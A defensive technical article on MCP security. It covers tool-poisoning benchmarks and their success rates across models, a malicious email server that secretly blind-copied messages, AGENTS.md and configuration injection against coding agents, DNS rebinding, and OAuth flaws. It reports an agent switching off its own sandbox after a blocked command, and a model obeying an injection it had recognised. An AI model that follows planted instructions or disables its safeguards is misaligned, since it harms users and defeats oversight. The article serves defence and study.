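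Koi described a tool that had earned its users' trust over 15 clean versions and had perhaps been legitimate for months. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15, which would make that clean record two days long. The number of stolen emails is also uncertain. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day, which it called a guess. It assumed 1,500 downloads a week, with a fifth of them in active use and each user sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, put total downloads at 1,643.

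This was ordinary supply-chain theft, and any other program that sent email through the package would have leaked it too. The agent made the theft harder to notice. The model supplied a recipient, a subject and a message, then the server's code added the blind copy and reported success, so neither the model nor a person approving the call could have seen the extra recipient. An agent may also send hundreds of emails without anyone checking each one. Koi adds that developers often install such servers without telling their security teams, so the servers aren't listed in any inventory.

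The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but installed copies kept working. Users had to remove the package themselves, search their mail logs for the attacker's address and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

Three studies measured tool poisoning, and they disagree about which models resist it. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote poisoned tools to accompany 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. The paper reports 1,312 or 1,348 test cases, depending on the version. In each test, the model received the definitions of a server's real tools and one poisoned tool, followed by a harmless user request. The attack succeeded if the model used a real tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description, so the poisoned tool itself never had to run.

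The attack's average success rate across 20 agents was 36.5%. The agents used 16 models, with four sizes of Qwen3 tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The attack succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o-mini, 59.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%.

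More capable models were often more vulnerable. Only 14.9% of the attacks succeeded against the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and switching on reasoning raised the rate for the smallest Qwen3 model from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, which helps the attacker as much as the user. Attacks that changed a parameter in a call the user had asked for succeeded most often, at 46.7%, perhaps because the model was still calling the expected tool.

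The wording of the malicious description also affected how often attacks worked. Wang and colleagues wrote descriptions that stated when to act, what to do and why it was necessary. When they instead used descriptions containing hostile text from a benchmark for injection through tool results, almost none of the attacks worked. A model that passes a test of one kind of injection may therefore fail a test of the other.

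In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues compared seven host applications: Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow. In November 2025 they tried four attacks on each: stealing files, secretly logging the user's activity, creating a deceptive link and running a downloaded script. They rated 16 of the 28 combinations safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. They rated Cursor unsafe on all four attacks and Cline unsafe on one, because it ran the downloaded script.

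The design of Huang and colleagues' study can't really support their conclusion that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Most of the hosts ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor used its default selection of several models, so the models may explain some of Cursor's poor result. Many of the safe results came from the model refusing, and two came from terminal programs that could not display a clickable link. The study gives better evidence about the hosts' own checks. Five of the seven hosts accepted tool descriptions without screening them, and the other two screened them only partially.

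Shaikh and Montaruli ran the largest and most recent of the three studies, in July 2026. They tested 18 models against 45 attack scenarios in eleven frameworks and through OpenAI's API without a framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Each agent had a trusted server with file and web tools, a hostile server, and a folder containing a planted secret. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the agents' tool calls run, and a separate web server recorded any contact with the attacker's address.

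Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the tests that gave a result. The rates varied enormously between models.

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 3: 43.7% |
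| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral's did worse, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, which is a big change from the refusal rates in *MCPTox*. However, in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection and still followed its instructions.

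The choice of framework mattered less. Nine of the twelve set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, although the differences were larger for some models. AG2's rate was only 4.6%, because its way of running tools rarely completed the outgoing call. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating this as a security feature, since the model still requests the call and a different set-up would carry it out.

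The 22.9% covers outcomes of different severity. In 255 tests, about 2.8% of those with a result, the planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's web server. Most of the other successes were calls that contained the attacker's address or read the planted file. Many of those calls went to dummy tools that recorded the request without sending anything, so 2.8% understates what a real attacker would get.

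Attack success rates from different studies are not comparable. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in *MCPTox* and 3.6% of the time in the 2026 study, which used different attacks, tools and criteria for success. The low rates for the newest Claude models also come from a fixed set of attacks based on published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data. Most of Li and colleagues' attacks through chains of skills succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Choosing a resistant model reduces the risk from a poisoned description but does not justify connecting an unvetted server.

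### Who checks the definitions

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings on frameworks and development kits to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, replied that it is supposed to pass on MCP information exactly as it arrives. Microsoft said the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack expects users to vet servers, but it agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

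The MCP development kit's maintainers answered that the protection against changed definitions is "host-side review of tool calls". Putting the check in the host is reasonable because a hostile server cannot skip it. But review achieves little when the host hides part of the arguments, as in the WhatsApp dialog. Reviewing calls also would not have revealed the blind copies in the Postmark case, so for now, whoever connects a server has to vet it.

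### Choosing a source

A listing in a public directory is weak evidence that a server is safe. In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, a report mainly about command execution on users' machines, OX Security describes submitting a harmless package, made to look like an attack, to 11 MCP directories, nine of which accepted it. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* says those nine carried out no review and only GitHub's managed registry blocked the package, which leaves one directory unexplained. Each directory received only one submission, so the test is better evidence about the nine that accepted the package than about how reliably GitHub's registry would catch a better-disguised server.

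It is safer to start from the service's own documentation and follow its link to the server. Anyone who had done this for Postmark would have found the GitHub project and no npm package. The exact package name also matters, because npm lets an organisation publish under a prefix that others can't use, but the same name without the prefix may be free for anyone to take. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a package called `mcp-server-postgres` that imitated the official server for the Postgres database in this way. It ran code during installation that sent out the computer's name, among other things, so reading its tool descriptions afterwards would not have prevented the leak.

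Waiting before adopting a new package or version also helps. The public malware record for `postmark-mcp`, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days after the malicious release, so a two-week delay would have been long enough for the record to appear before installation. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because delaying them leaves known flaws unpatched.

### Reading the descriptions as code

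The reviewer should read the full response to a `tools/list` request, since a host's settings screen may shorten it. Getting this response from a local server requires starting the server, which the reviewer should do only in a sandbox. The review should cover every field the model might see, including parameter descriptions and annotations. In the 2026 study, instructions hidden in annotations worked 24.3% of the time.

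The pattern that Wang and colleagues used to write effective attacks also helps to find them. A sentence in a tool description is suspicious if it sets a condition for acting, asks for something unrelated to the tool's job and gives a reason why this is essential. Other warning signs are file paths, outside addresses, requests to keep something from the user, and parameters with no obvious purpose, such as a free-text note on a tool that adds numbers. Honest developers often mention another tool on the same server, for example to recommend a newer version, but they have little reason to give rules for using another server's tools.

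### Fixing the version and hashing the definitions

After approving a server, the operator should pin it and its dependencies to exact versions, so that the host doesn't install newer ones automatically. This is impossible for a remote server, because whoever runs it can change the code at any time.

Tool definitions need a separate check, which works for both local and remote servers. Invariant Labs recommended it in its first notice:

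1. When the user approves the server, the host puts each tool definition into a standard format, so that a harmless change in the order of the fields makes no difference.
2. It calculates a hash of each definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and stores it with the server's identity.
3. Whenever it receives the tool list again, it recalculates the hashes before the model sees any of the definitions.
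4. If a definition has changed or a new tool has appeared, the host withholds that tool, shows the user the difference and asks for approval.

The host that the agent uses has to make this comparison, because a hostile server could send clean definitions to a reviewer and poisoned ones to a chosen group of users. Invariant Labs notes that its WhatsApp attack could be targeted this way. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compares definitions between requests, although doing so would add negligible overhead.

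Version fixing and hashing catch different attacks.

| Attack | Fixed version | Hash of the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: the same program supplies a new description at its second start | Misses it | Catches it |
| `postmark-mcp`: an update adds a line of code and leaves the descriptions alone | Blocks it until someone approves the update | Misses it |
| A remote server's operator changes what a tool does but not its description | Not possible | Misses it |
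| The description was already poisoned when the user approved it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The server puts hostile text in a tool's result | Misses it | Misses it |

A matching hash shows only that a tool's definition has not changed. A server's email tool can start copying messages to a stranger while its definition stays the same. Detecting that requires reviewing each code update or monitoring where the server sends data.

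Hashing also produces false alarms, because honest developers edit their descriptions. If the host only reports that something has changed, users will soon approve every change without looking. Showing the old and new wording side by side lets users review the change properly, and in an organisation one person can review it for everyone.

### What scanners and signatures add

Scanners search descriptions for signs of poisoning. To test how well this works, Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for instructions mentioning tools or web addresses, for encoded text, and for descriptions longer than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). The check for instructions caught all 20, and the other two checks added only false alarms.

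Some of the attacks the scanner missed were among the most effective. One type, which used Chinese or German text to present the theft as a compliance requirement, worked 66.0% of the time. The scanner's patterns did not cover other languages. It also missed invisible characters, although these did not work on any model. Some of the missed attacks were not in the descriptions, so no description scanner could have found them. A more advanced scanner might do better on the rest, but an attacker can test a description against any public scanner before releasing it.

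Large scans also flag more than anyone can easily review. The security company Island scanned 33,563 published builds of MCP servers and reported at least one finding for 49% of them. About 36% matched a rule that Island treats as a priority for review. Island says these findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and many may reflect powerful tools working as intended. Scanners are useful for deciding which descriptions to read first, but a clean result should not replace reading them.

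A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key released a package or definition and that nobody has altered it since. This protects against someone who tampers with an honest developer's server without having the key. A dishonest developer can sign a hostile version, so a signature would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack. In the Postmark case, it would have helped only if someone had checked that the key belonged to Postmark. Huang and colleagues recommend signed tool definitions but did not test them.

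A registry that verifies publishers can do that identity check for its users, but it would also have to review every update to catch a server that turns malicious later. An organisation that can't rely on a registry for this can keep its own list of approved servers and set its hosts to refuse everything else. The list would record the source, exact version and definition hashes of each server.

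## Running servers on the user's own machine

A list of approved servers controls which servers a host may start, but it does not limit what a server can do once it is running. Because a local server normally runs with the user's own privileges, it can open any file and contact any network address that the user can, whatever its tool definitions contain. MCP's maintainers accept this in their *Security Policy*, which states that a malicious stdio server can execute arbitrary code "by virtue of being run" and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

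Installing a local server adds an entry to the host's configuration file with a command, such as `python`, and its arguments, such as the name of the file that contains the server. The host runs the command and waits for an MCP server to answer, without first checking that the command starts one. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* demonstrates that if the command does something else, the official development kits still run it and only then report an error. A user who sees a failed connection may wrongly assume that the command did nothing.

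The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes three kinds of attack. An attacker can put a harmful command in the configuration, put harmful code in a server that an ordinary command starts, or reach a legitimate server that the user has left running.

### A harmful command in the configuration

Here the attacker needs the host to accept a configuration entry that the user didn't write, such as one in an installation link or a shared software project.

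Until August 2025, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI would start servers listed in any project a developer opened with it. Check Point Research found that a project could include a small settings file that pointed Codex to a configuration folder inside the same project. Codex then ran the commands listed there without asking. According to *MCP Security in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex also did not check an entry again when it changed, so an attacker could have later replaced a harmless command with a malicious one. Version 0.23.0 stopped such settings files from silently redirecting Codex.

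Some hosts ask whether the user trusts a project folder before loading its configuration. The security company PromptArmor describes a way around this check. A user downloads a safe open-source project and marks its folder as trusted. A later update then adds a hostile configuration, which the user's earlier decision already covers. The WhatsApp attack used the same kind of rug pull, but with a tool description instead of a command.

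### Harmful code behind an ordinary command

The command that starts a hostile server can look normal, as it did with `postmark-mcp`. That package stole only the emails it handled, but it could also have read login keys, saved documents and the host's configuration file, which often contains credentials for other servers. Unlike the poisoned addition tool, it would not have needed the model to fetch them, so a model that resists prompt injection offers no protection against such theft.

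### An honest server that a web page can reach

A stdio server has no network port for other programs to connect to, but some developers run a Streamable HTTP server on their own machine, for example to share it between several hosts. The server then listens on a port at localhost, a name for the machine itself, whose address is usually 127.0.0.1. Other programs on the machine can reach that address, including the web browser, which runs code from every site the user visits. Developers may still be tempted to leave out sign-in because other computers normally cannot reach it.

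Browsers have a rule for this, the same-origin policy. A script can normally read replies only from the site it came from, which the browser identifies by protocol, name and port. DNS rebinding gets around the rule by changing the numerical address behind the name:

1. The user opens a page on the attacker's domain. The browser looks up the domain in DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses, and connects to the attacker's web server.
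2. The page loads a script and stays open. The attacker has set the DNS answer to expire within seconds.
3. The attacker changes the domain's DNS record to 127.0.0.1.
4. The script sends another request to the same domain. The browser looks the name up again and this time connects to the server on the user's machine.
5. The name and port are still the same, so the browser lets the script read the reply.

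The script can now list the local server's tools and call them. If the server can read files, the attacker can read them through it. These calls bypass the host and its model, so the user sees no request for approval.

MCP Inspector, the testing program mentioned earlier, was especially dangerous to leave open in this way because it runs commands as part of its normal work. It consists of a web page for the developer and a proxy that starts the server under test. Versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the page and the proxy, a flaw with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 (OSV, *CVE-2025-49596*, 2025). Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, described it as one of the first critical flaws of its kind in Anthropic's MCP software. Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, had reported both the command execution and the DNS rebinding.

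Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes a simpler attack that does not need rebinding. A malicious page sends its request straight to 0.0.0.0, an address that some systems treat as the local machine. The same-origin policy would stop the page from reading the response, but by then the proxy has run the command. With rebinding, the attacker can also read the response.

A researcher first reported the flaw on March 26, 2025, and the maintainers fixed it in June. According to the security company SOCRadar, version 0.14.1 added authentication between the page and the proxy, along with checks on the `Host` and `Origin` headers of each web request. The `Host` header contains the host name from the address the browser requested, which in a rebinding attack is the attacker's domain. The `Origin` header names the site whose page sent the request, which reveals the direct attack. Scripts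 on a web page can't forge either header, but another program on the machine can, so the authentication is still necessary.

The official TypeScript and Python development kits included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default (CVE-2025-66414 and CVE-2025-66416, respectively). In December 2025, version 1.24.0 of the TypeScript kit and version 1.23.0 of the Python kit turned it on for servers that developers set up on localhost in the standard way. Developers who assemble the web server by hand still have to configure this protection.

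### The dispute over stdio commands

In April 2026 OX Security argued that the official kits make it far too easy for an attacker to supply a startup command. Its research began with GPT Researcher, an application that lets users add a stdio server by entering a command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, every command the team entered ran on the machine hosting the application, even when no MCP server started. The team first suspected a LangChain adapter, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's kits, which run whatever command the application gives them.

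OX Security called this a critical, systemic vulnerability and estimated that it exposed up to 200,000 installations. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms, and its table of ten affected products listed patches for three.

Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only web connections in its form for adding servers, but its backend also accepted stdio entries. OX Security intercepted a request to test a connection, changed the connection type to stdio and ran a command on Letta's production servers. LangFlow, a program owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who requested one, so an attacker could add a server without logging in. OX Security found more than 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet. Flowise filtered the input by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters, but one of the allowed commands was `npx`, which has an option for running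 any other command.

In each of these cases, an outsider chooses a command that runs on someone else's machine. On a desktop, the person who edits the configuration usually owns the account and could type the same command into a terminal. That makes the finding narrower than the headline figure suggests. Smimite makes the same point in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, but took the report seriously enough to audit one of the company's own servers.

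OX Security contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026. In a reply quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic said the reported behavior was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that it considered the design "a secure default". LangChain answered that application authors must validate untrusted input, and the maintainers of FastMCP, another MCP library, said that stdio is meant to start a process.

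In a different statement, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said there was no valid vulnerability because the user must explicitly permit "the file change". This seems to refer to a coding agent that proposes an edit to its own configuration. It does not address the LangFlow case, where the machine's owner had no chance to refuse. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters and to state that developers are responsible for securing their code.

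OX Security thinks this leaves too much to people who are not security specialists. SecurityWeek reports its view that placing the entire burden on developers "guarantees vulnerability at scale". It proposed several changes to the kits:

- Developers could define the permitted commands in advance, so that users only choose from a list.
- The kit could refuse arbitrary commands unless the developer sets a flag that marks the operation as dangerous.
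- The kit could start only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares what to run.

A list of permitted program names would fail as it did at Flowise, because `npx` and `python` exist to run other code. A list of complete commands with fixed arguments would work, but developers can already write one without any change to the kit. The warning flag would not stop a developer who wants to accept users' commands, but it would make that choice easy to find in a code review. Existing applications would have to adopt the new version of a kit before it protected them, so OX Security's claim that a change to the kits would instantly protect everything built on them is too strong.

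Anthropic is right that a kit for starting local programs has to run commands, and that this is not a flaw when the machine's owner supplies the commands. But OX Security made more than 30 disclosures arising from the same design, which is decent evidence that developers miss the danger. A warning flag would take little effort to add.

For now, developers have much the same work under either position. They should treat the command and its arguments like access to a terminal, and never build either from an outsider's text. The code that starts the server should check them, because an attacker can bypass a form, as happened at Letta. If Anthropic's view prevails, each application has to get this right separately. OX Security's approach would make the safe behaviour the default, but a developer who switched it off would still have to do this work.

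### Agents that edit their own configuration

An attacker can add a startup command through an agent using only text. The configuration is a file, many agents can edit files, and hostile text can lead an agent to add a server. Ordinary prompt injection depends on text in the context, but a new server entry remains in the configuration after the conversation ends, and the host runs its command without any input from the model.

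OX Security found that a malicious website can make Windsurf, a coding application, run a command on the user's machine (CVE-2026-30615). The user visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf contacts the site, the site returns different content, which tells the agent to edit `mcp.json`, the file that lists its servers. Windsurf edits the file without showing the user the change, and the new entry's command runs immediately. OX Security calls this "zero-click", although the user has to visit the site and copy the prompt first. It also considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but says that attacks on them need further action by the user.

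Attackers have tried something similar outside the laboratory. In a case from October 2026, a coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install `function-color`, a malicious npm package, but software from the company Forever Security stopped it. The instruction came from an `AGENTS.md` file, which developers use to give coding agents instructions for a project, in the Downloads folder where the agent was working. Forever Security published its findings on October 22 as *Markdown Is the New Executable*, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026).

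The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then reproduced the attack on Codex, which follows an `AGENTS.md` file only in a trusted folder. Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Whatever task it received, Codex first added a server called "project tools" to its configuration and then installed the package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports a success rate of more than 90%, mostly in tests with a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. Because the configuration applied to the whole computer, every later Codex session loaded the attacker's server, in every project.

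The planted file was 13 KB long and read like a dull set of engineering guidelines. Its length and tone seem to have mattered, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote their own instruction file for it, which told it to change the address where it sends requests to the model. The file described the new address as a company gateway, but it belonged to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half the tests. Each request then sent the user's login token to this server, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the server could also return fake model responses telling Claude Code to run commands. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers ran code within the first session through a helper agent.

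Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. The researchers showed that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, so a web page is a plausible but unconfirmed source. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site Bleeping Computer confirmed the download method with a harmless file. About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least occasionally. Roughly a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could visit the page that plants the file.

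A compromised software library can also plant an instruction file for an agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test library that detected Codex and wrote an `AGENTS.md` file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program Codex was working on and leave this out of its summary. OpenAI replied that the attack added little to the risk from a compromised library, which can already run code. That is reasonable when the library and the agent have the same access. But if the library runs in a sandbox and the agent runs outside it, a planted file lets the library use the agent's wider access.

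OpenAI and Anthropic could make their hosts safer, although Weizman and Samet say the companies have nothing to patch because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. A host could refuse to let the agent add servers or change the model's address, or require the user's approval for each such change. Codex might still have installed the package, but the attacker's server would not have appeared in every later session.

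### From consent to access tokens

The host should show the user the full command before running it for the first time. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires this of hosts that offer one-click installation. They must display the exact, unshortened command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve or cancel. VS Code and Cursor already had such dialogs. Delimarsky admits that users may still approve a harmful command and that attackers may disguise one.

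The requirement covers only one-click installation, so a host can comply and still start, without asking the user, a server that arrived with a project or that an agent added to the configuration. Asking about every new entry, whatever its source, is safer. The host should also store the approved command and ask again if any part changes, which would address PromptArmor's trusted-folder case.

The agent must not be able to edit the configuration file, or it may be able to change a command or remove the need for approval. Blocking the host's file-editing tool is not enough, because the agent may still be able to write to the file through terminal commands or a connected file server. The operating system should enforce the restriction. For example, the agent's tools can run under an account that can read the file but not change it.

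Sandbox settings and the model's address need the same protection. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that after the sandbox blocked a planted command, Cursor's agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the attacker's page contained no instruction to do so. Users can also reduce the risk by keeping agents out of the Downloads folder, reading any instruction files they didn't write and checking their settings for unfamiliar servers.

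A sandbox limits what a server can do if it turns out to be hostile. The operator should give the server no access at first, then add only what it needs. A server that searches one folder of documents needs to read that folder and may need no network connection, while a database server needs its own password and a connection to one database. Containers and virtual machines can restrict both file access and network connections. The older Unix mechanism `chroot`, which the MCP guidance also mentions, restricts file access but not network connections, so it isn't enough by itself. The operator should also install the server inside the sandbox, since packages such as the false Postgres server run code during installation.

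Operators can give each server its own sandbox or put the whole agent in one virtual machine. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* recommends running fully autonomous agents in isolated virtual machines with limited outbound connections. A virtual machine protects the rest of the computer, but a hostile server inside it may still read the files and credentials of other servers there. Servers from different sources are safer in separate sandboxes, especially if one holds valuable keys.

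Model Context Protocol guidance recommends stdio for the connection between host and server because it lets only the client access the server. This blocks DNS rebinding attacks but doesn't protect against a harmful startup command or a hostile server.

A local server that has to use HTTP should require a token with every request and check the `Host` and `Origin` headers. It should also listen only on localhost, so that other computers can't reach it. On some systems it can use a Unix domain socket instead of a port, so that file permissions control which accounts can connect. A token keeps out web pages and other users of the machine, but malware running under the user's own account may be able to read the token from the host's configuration.

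### Data the server needs to do its job

Even a well-designed sandbox would not have stopped the Postmark theft. Suppose the user had blocked `postmark-mcp` from reading any personal files and allowed it to contact only Postmark's email service. The server would still have needed access to each email to send it, and the blind copy would have left through the same permitted connection.

A server can also receive private data that it cannot fetch itself. The security company Praetorian built a hostile local server called `conversation_assistant`, which offered to analyse and store messages, and connected it to Claude alongside the official server for the messaging service Slack. The attacker posts encoded commands in the user's Slack workspace. When the user asks Claude to read the messages, the commands enter the context, and the hostile server obtains Slack data through access the user has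 already authorised. Hiding the Slack credentials from the hostile server does not prevent this, because it never contacts Slack.

Removing the hostile server's network connection would stop it from sending the messages out directly, but it could still return text containing instructions for the model to send them with another tool. The restriction is also practical only for servers that can work offline, such as a message analyser, and would stop an email server from working.

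## Signing in to remote servers

A remote server runs on its operator's machine, so it cannot open the user's files the way a local server can. But anyone who finds its address can send it a request, and because MCP makes sign-in optional, many operators have left it out.

### How many servers are open

*MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a search by Censys, an internet-scanning company, for MCP servers that respond to clients that haven't signed in. Censys found 12,520 on April 28, 2026, four days after scanning began, and more than 21,000 by May 6. Of the servers found on April 28, 11,379 listed at least one tool. More than 1,000 advertised direct access to databases, and about 90 offered a tool with a name like `run_command`. Censys never called the tools, so some of these servers may require credentials for calls. At least one server looked like a decoy.

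Later counts also found weak or missing authentication on many servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026), published in August, reports that 380 of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, the sign-in system that MCP uses. Some of the 380 asked for a fixed token or key instead, but some of those tokens were predictable or empty. In the newest count, Aleinikov (2026) reports in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication.

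*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports a very different result for servers listed in two public registries. Of the 76 that accepted a connection, 63 required sign-in, 7 were open and 6 failed. Smithery, a hosting platform that puts its own sign-in step in front of its customers' servers, hosted 56 of the 76. None of those was open, compared with 7 of the 20 hosted elsewhere.

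How each study found its servers probably explains much of the gap. An internet-wide scan picks up test installations that nobody meant to publish, while a registry lists servers that someone chose to advertise. Neither method covers servers inside company networks, so none of these percentages describes MCP as a whole. Operators can check their own server by sending `tools/list` and `tools/call` requests from outside without a token. The server should refuse both if sign-in is supposed to protect all of it.

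### One sign-in from start to finish

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. Suppose a user connects an assistant to a remote calendar server. The Model Context Protocol specification of July 2026 sets out the following steps, with details of the search for a login service in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026):

1. The client sends a request without a token. The calendar server refuses it and can include the address of a document that explains where to sign in. **The server supplies this address.** If it gives none, the client looks in standard places on the server's own domain.
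2. The client fetches the document, which names one or more authorization servers. **The server supplies these addresses too.**
3. The client fetches a second document, from the authorization server it has chosen. This lists the login page and the token endpoint, the address where the client will later collect its token. **If the calendar server named an authorization server run by an attacker, the attacker supplies these addresses.**
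4. The client needs an ID that the authorization server recognises. It can use one from an earlier registration, give the address of a document describing itself, or register on the spot, a method that the July 2026 version deprecates.
5. The client makes up a one-time secret and opens the login page in the user's browser. The request contains a scrambled form of the secret, the permissions the client wants, the address of the calendar server and a redirect address, where the browser should go afterwards.
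6. The user signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with an authorization code.
7. The client sends the code and the original secret to the token endpoint and receives an access token. Someone who had only intercepted the code could not do this without the secret. This protection is called PKCE.
8. The client attaches the token to every request, and the calendar server checks it each time.

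In most uses of OAuth, a developer picks the login service while writing the application. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that an MCP host instead connects to many servers, each of which may name a different authorization server that the client has never dealt with. The client therefore receives addresses from unknown parties, and the damage a malicious address can do depends on whether the client fetches it, opens it in a browser or sends credentials to it.

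### Addresses that lead into a private network

A hostile server can point the discovery addresses at locations that the client can reach but the attacker cannot, such as a router's administration page on an office network or 169.254.169.254, where the large cloud providers give a virtual machine its own credentials. Web developers call this attack server-side request forgery.

*MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, by the penetration tester Belt, reports that the attack worked against the Python and TypeScript development kits, Claude Desktop and Claude Code. The attacker did not see the internal reply directly and had to rely on timing and error messages, which can be enough to learn which internal services exist. Model Context Protocol guidance warns that a client may also leak parts of a reply in its errors, and that a request to a false token endpoint can change something on an internal service.

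The guidance recommends that clients require HTTPS and block private network addresses, including in redirects. Developers should use an established library for this, because attackers can write an IP address in unusual forms that a home-made filter will miss. DNS rebinding can also defeat the filter if the client looks up a domain name once to check it and again to connect. A client running in a data centre is safer behind an outbound proxy that blocks internal destinations. The guidance requires such clients to consider this risk, but it only recommends the individual protections.

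### Login addresses that run code

CVE-2025-6514, disclosed in July 2025, is a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a proxy that connects local clients to remote servers. The proxy passed the login address it received from the server to the command line, so a hostile server could include a command in the address.

More than a year later, *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (The Hacker News, 2026) described almost the same bug in the coding agent OpenCode. On Windows, and on the Linux environment inside Windows, OpenCode launched the browser with a helper package called `open`. The helper built a PowerShell command around the address without neutralising special characters, so any command in the address ran with the developer's own access. The developer had to start the sign-in, as adding the server to the configuration was not enough to trigger the bug.

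The attack works with an ordinary HTTPS address, so checking that the address begins with HTTPS does not prevent it. The program should pass the address to the browser as a value, without building a command from it, much as a parameterised query handles values in SQL. OpenCode already avoided the shell on macOS and Linux, so the attack did not work there. The helper's developers had known about the Windows risk since 2023 and had fixed it in a later version, but OpenCode still used an older one.

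Pillar Security reported the flaw on August 29, 2026, and proposed a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed it in version 1.18.33 on September 28 but did not publish an advisory or request a CVE number. Anomaly argued that servers a user configures are outside its trust boundary. This argument is reasonable for local servers but much weaker for remote ones, because a user who connects to a remote server agrees to send it requests and has no reason to expect it to run commands on their computer.

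A trustworthy server's host name can also pass to a new owner. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports on an OX Security study of 5,095 host names from three MCP registries. More than 2% no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. Anyone who buys one can respond to every client still configured to use it. The OpenCode flaw has no CVE number, so vulnerability scanners won't flag old installations and users have to check the version themselves.

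### A genuine login page and a false token endpoint

A flaw in MCP's official Python development kit was announced in September 2026. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the kit did not always check where sign-in addresses came from.

The attacker needed the user to connect to a hostile MCP server. That server directed the client to a sign-in document that listed a genuine login page, perhaps the user's own company login, and a token endpoint belonging to the attacker. The user signed in on the genuine page and approved access. The login service returned a real authorization code to the client, which sent it to the attacker.

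PKCE gave no protection, because the client sent its one-time secret along with the code. It also sent its client secret, if it had one, which is a long-lived password that identifies the application to the login service. The attacker could send all of this to the real token endpoint and get an access token with whatever permissions the application had. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test.

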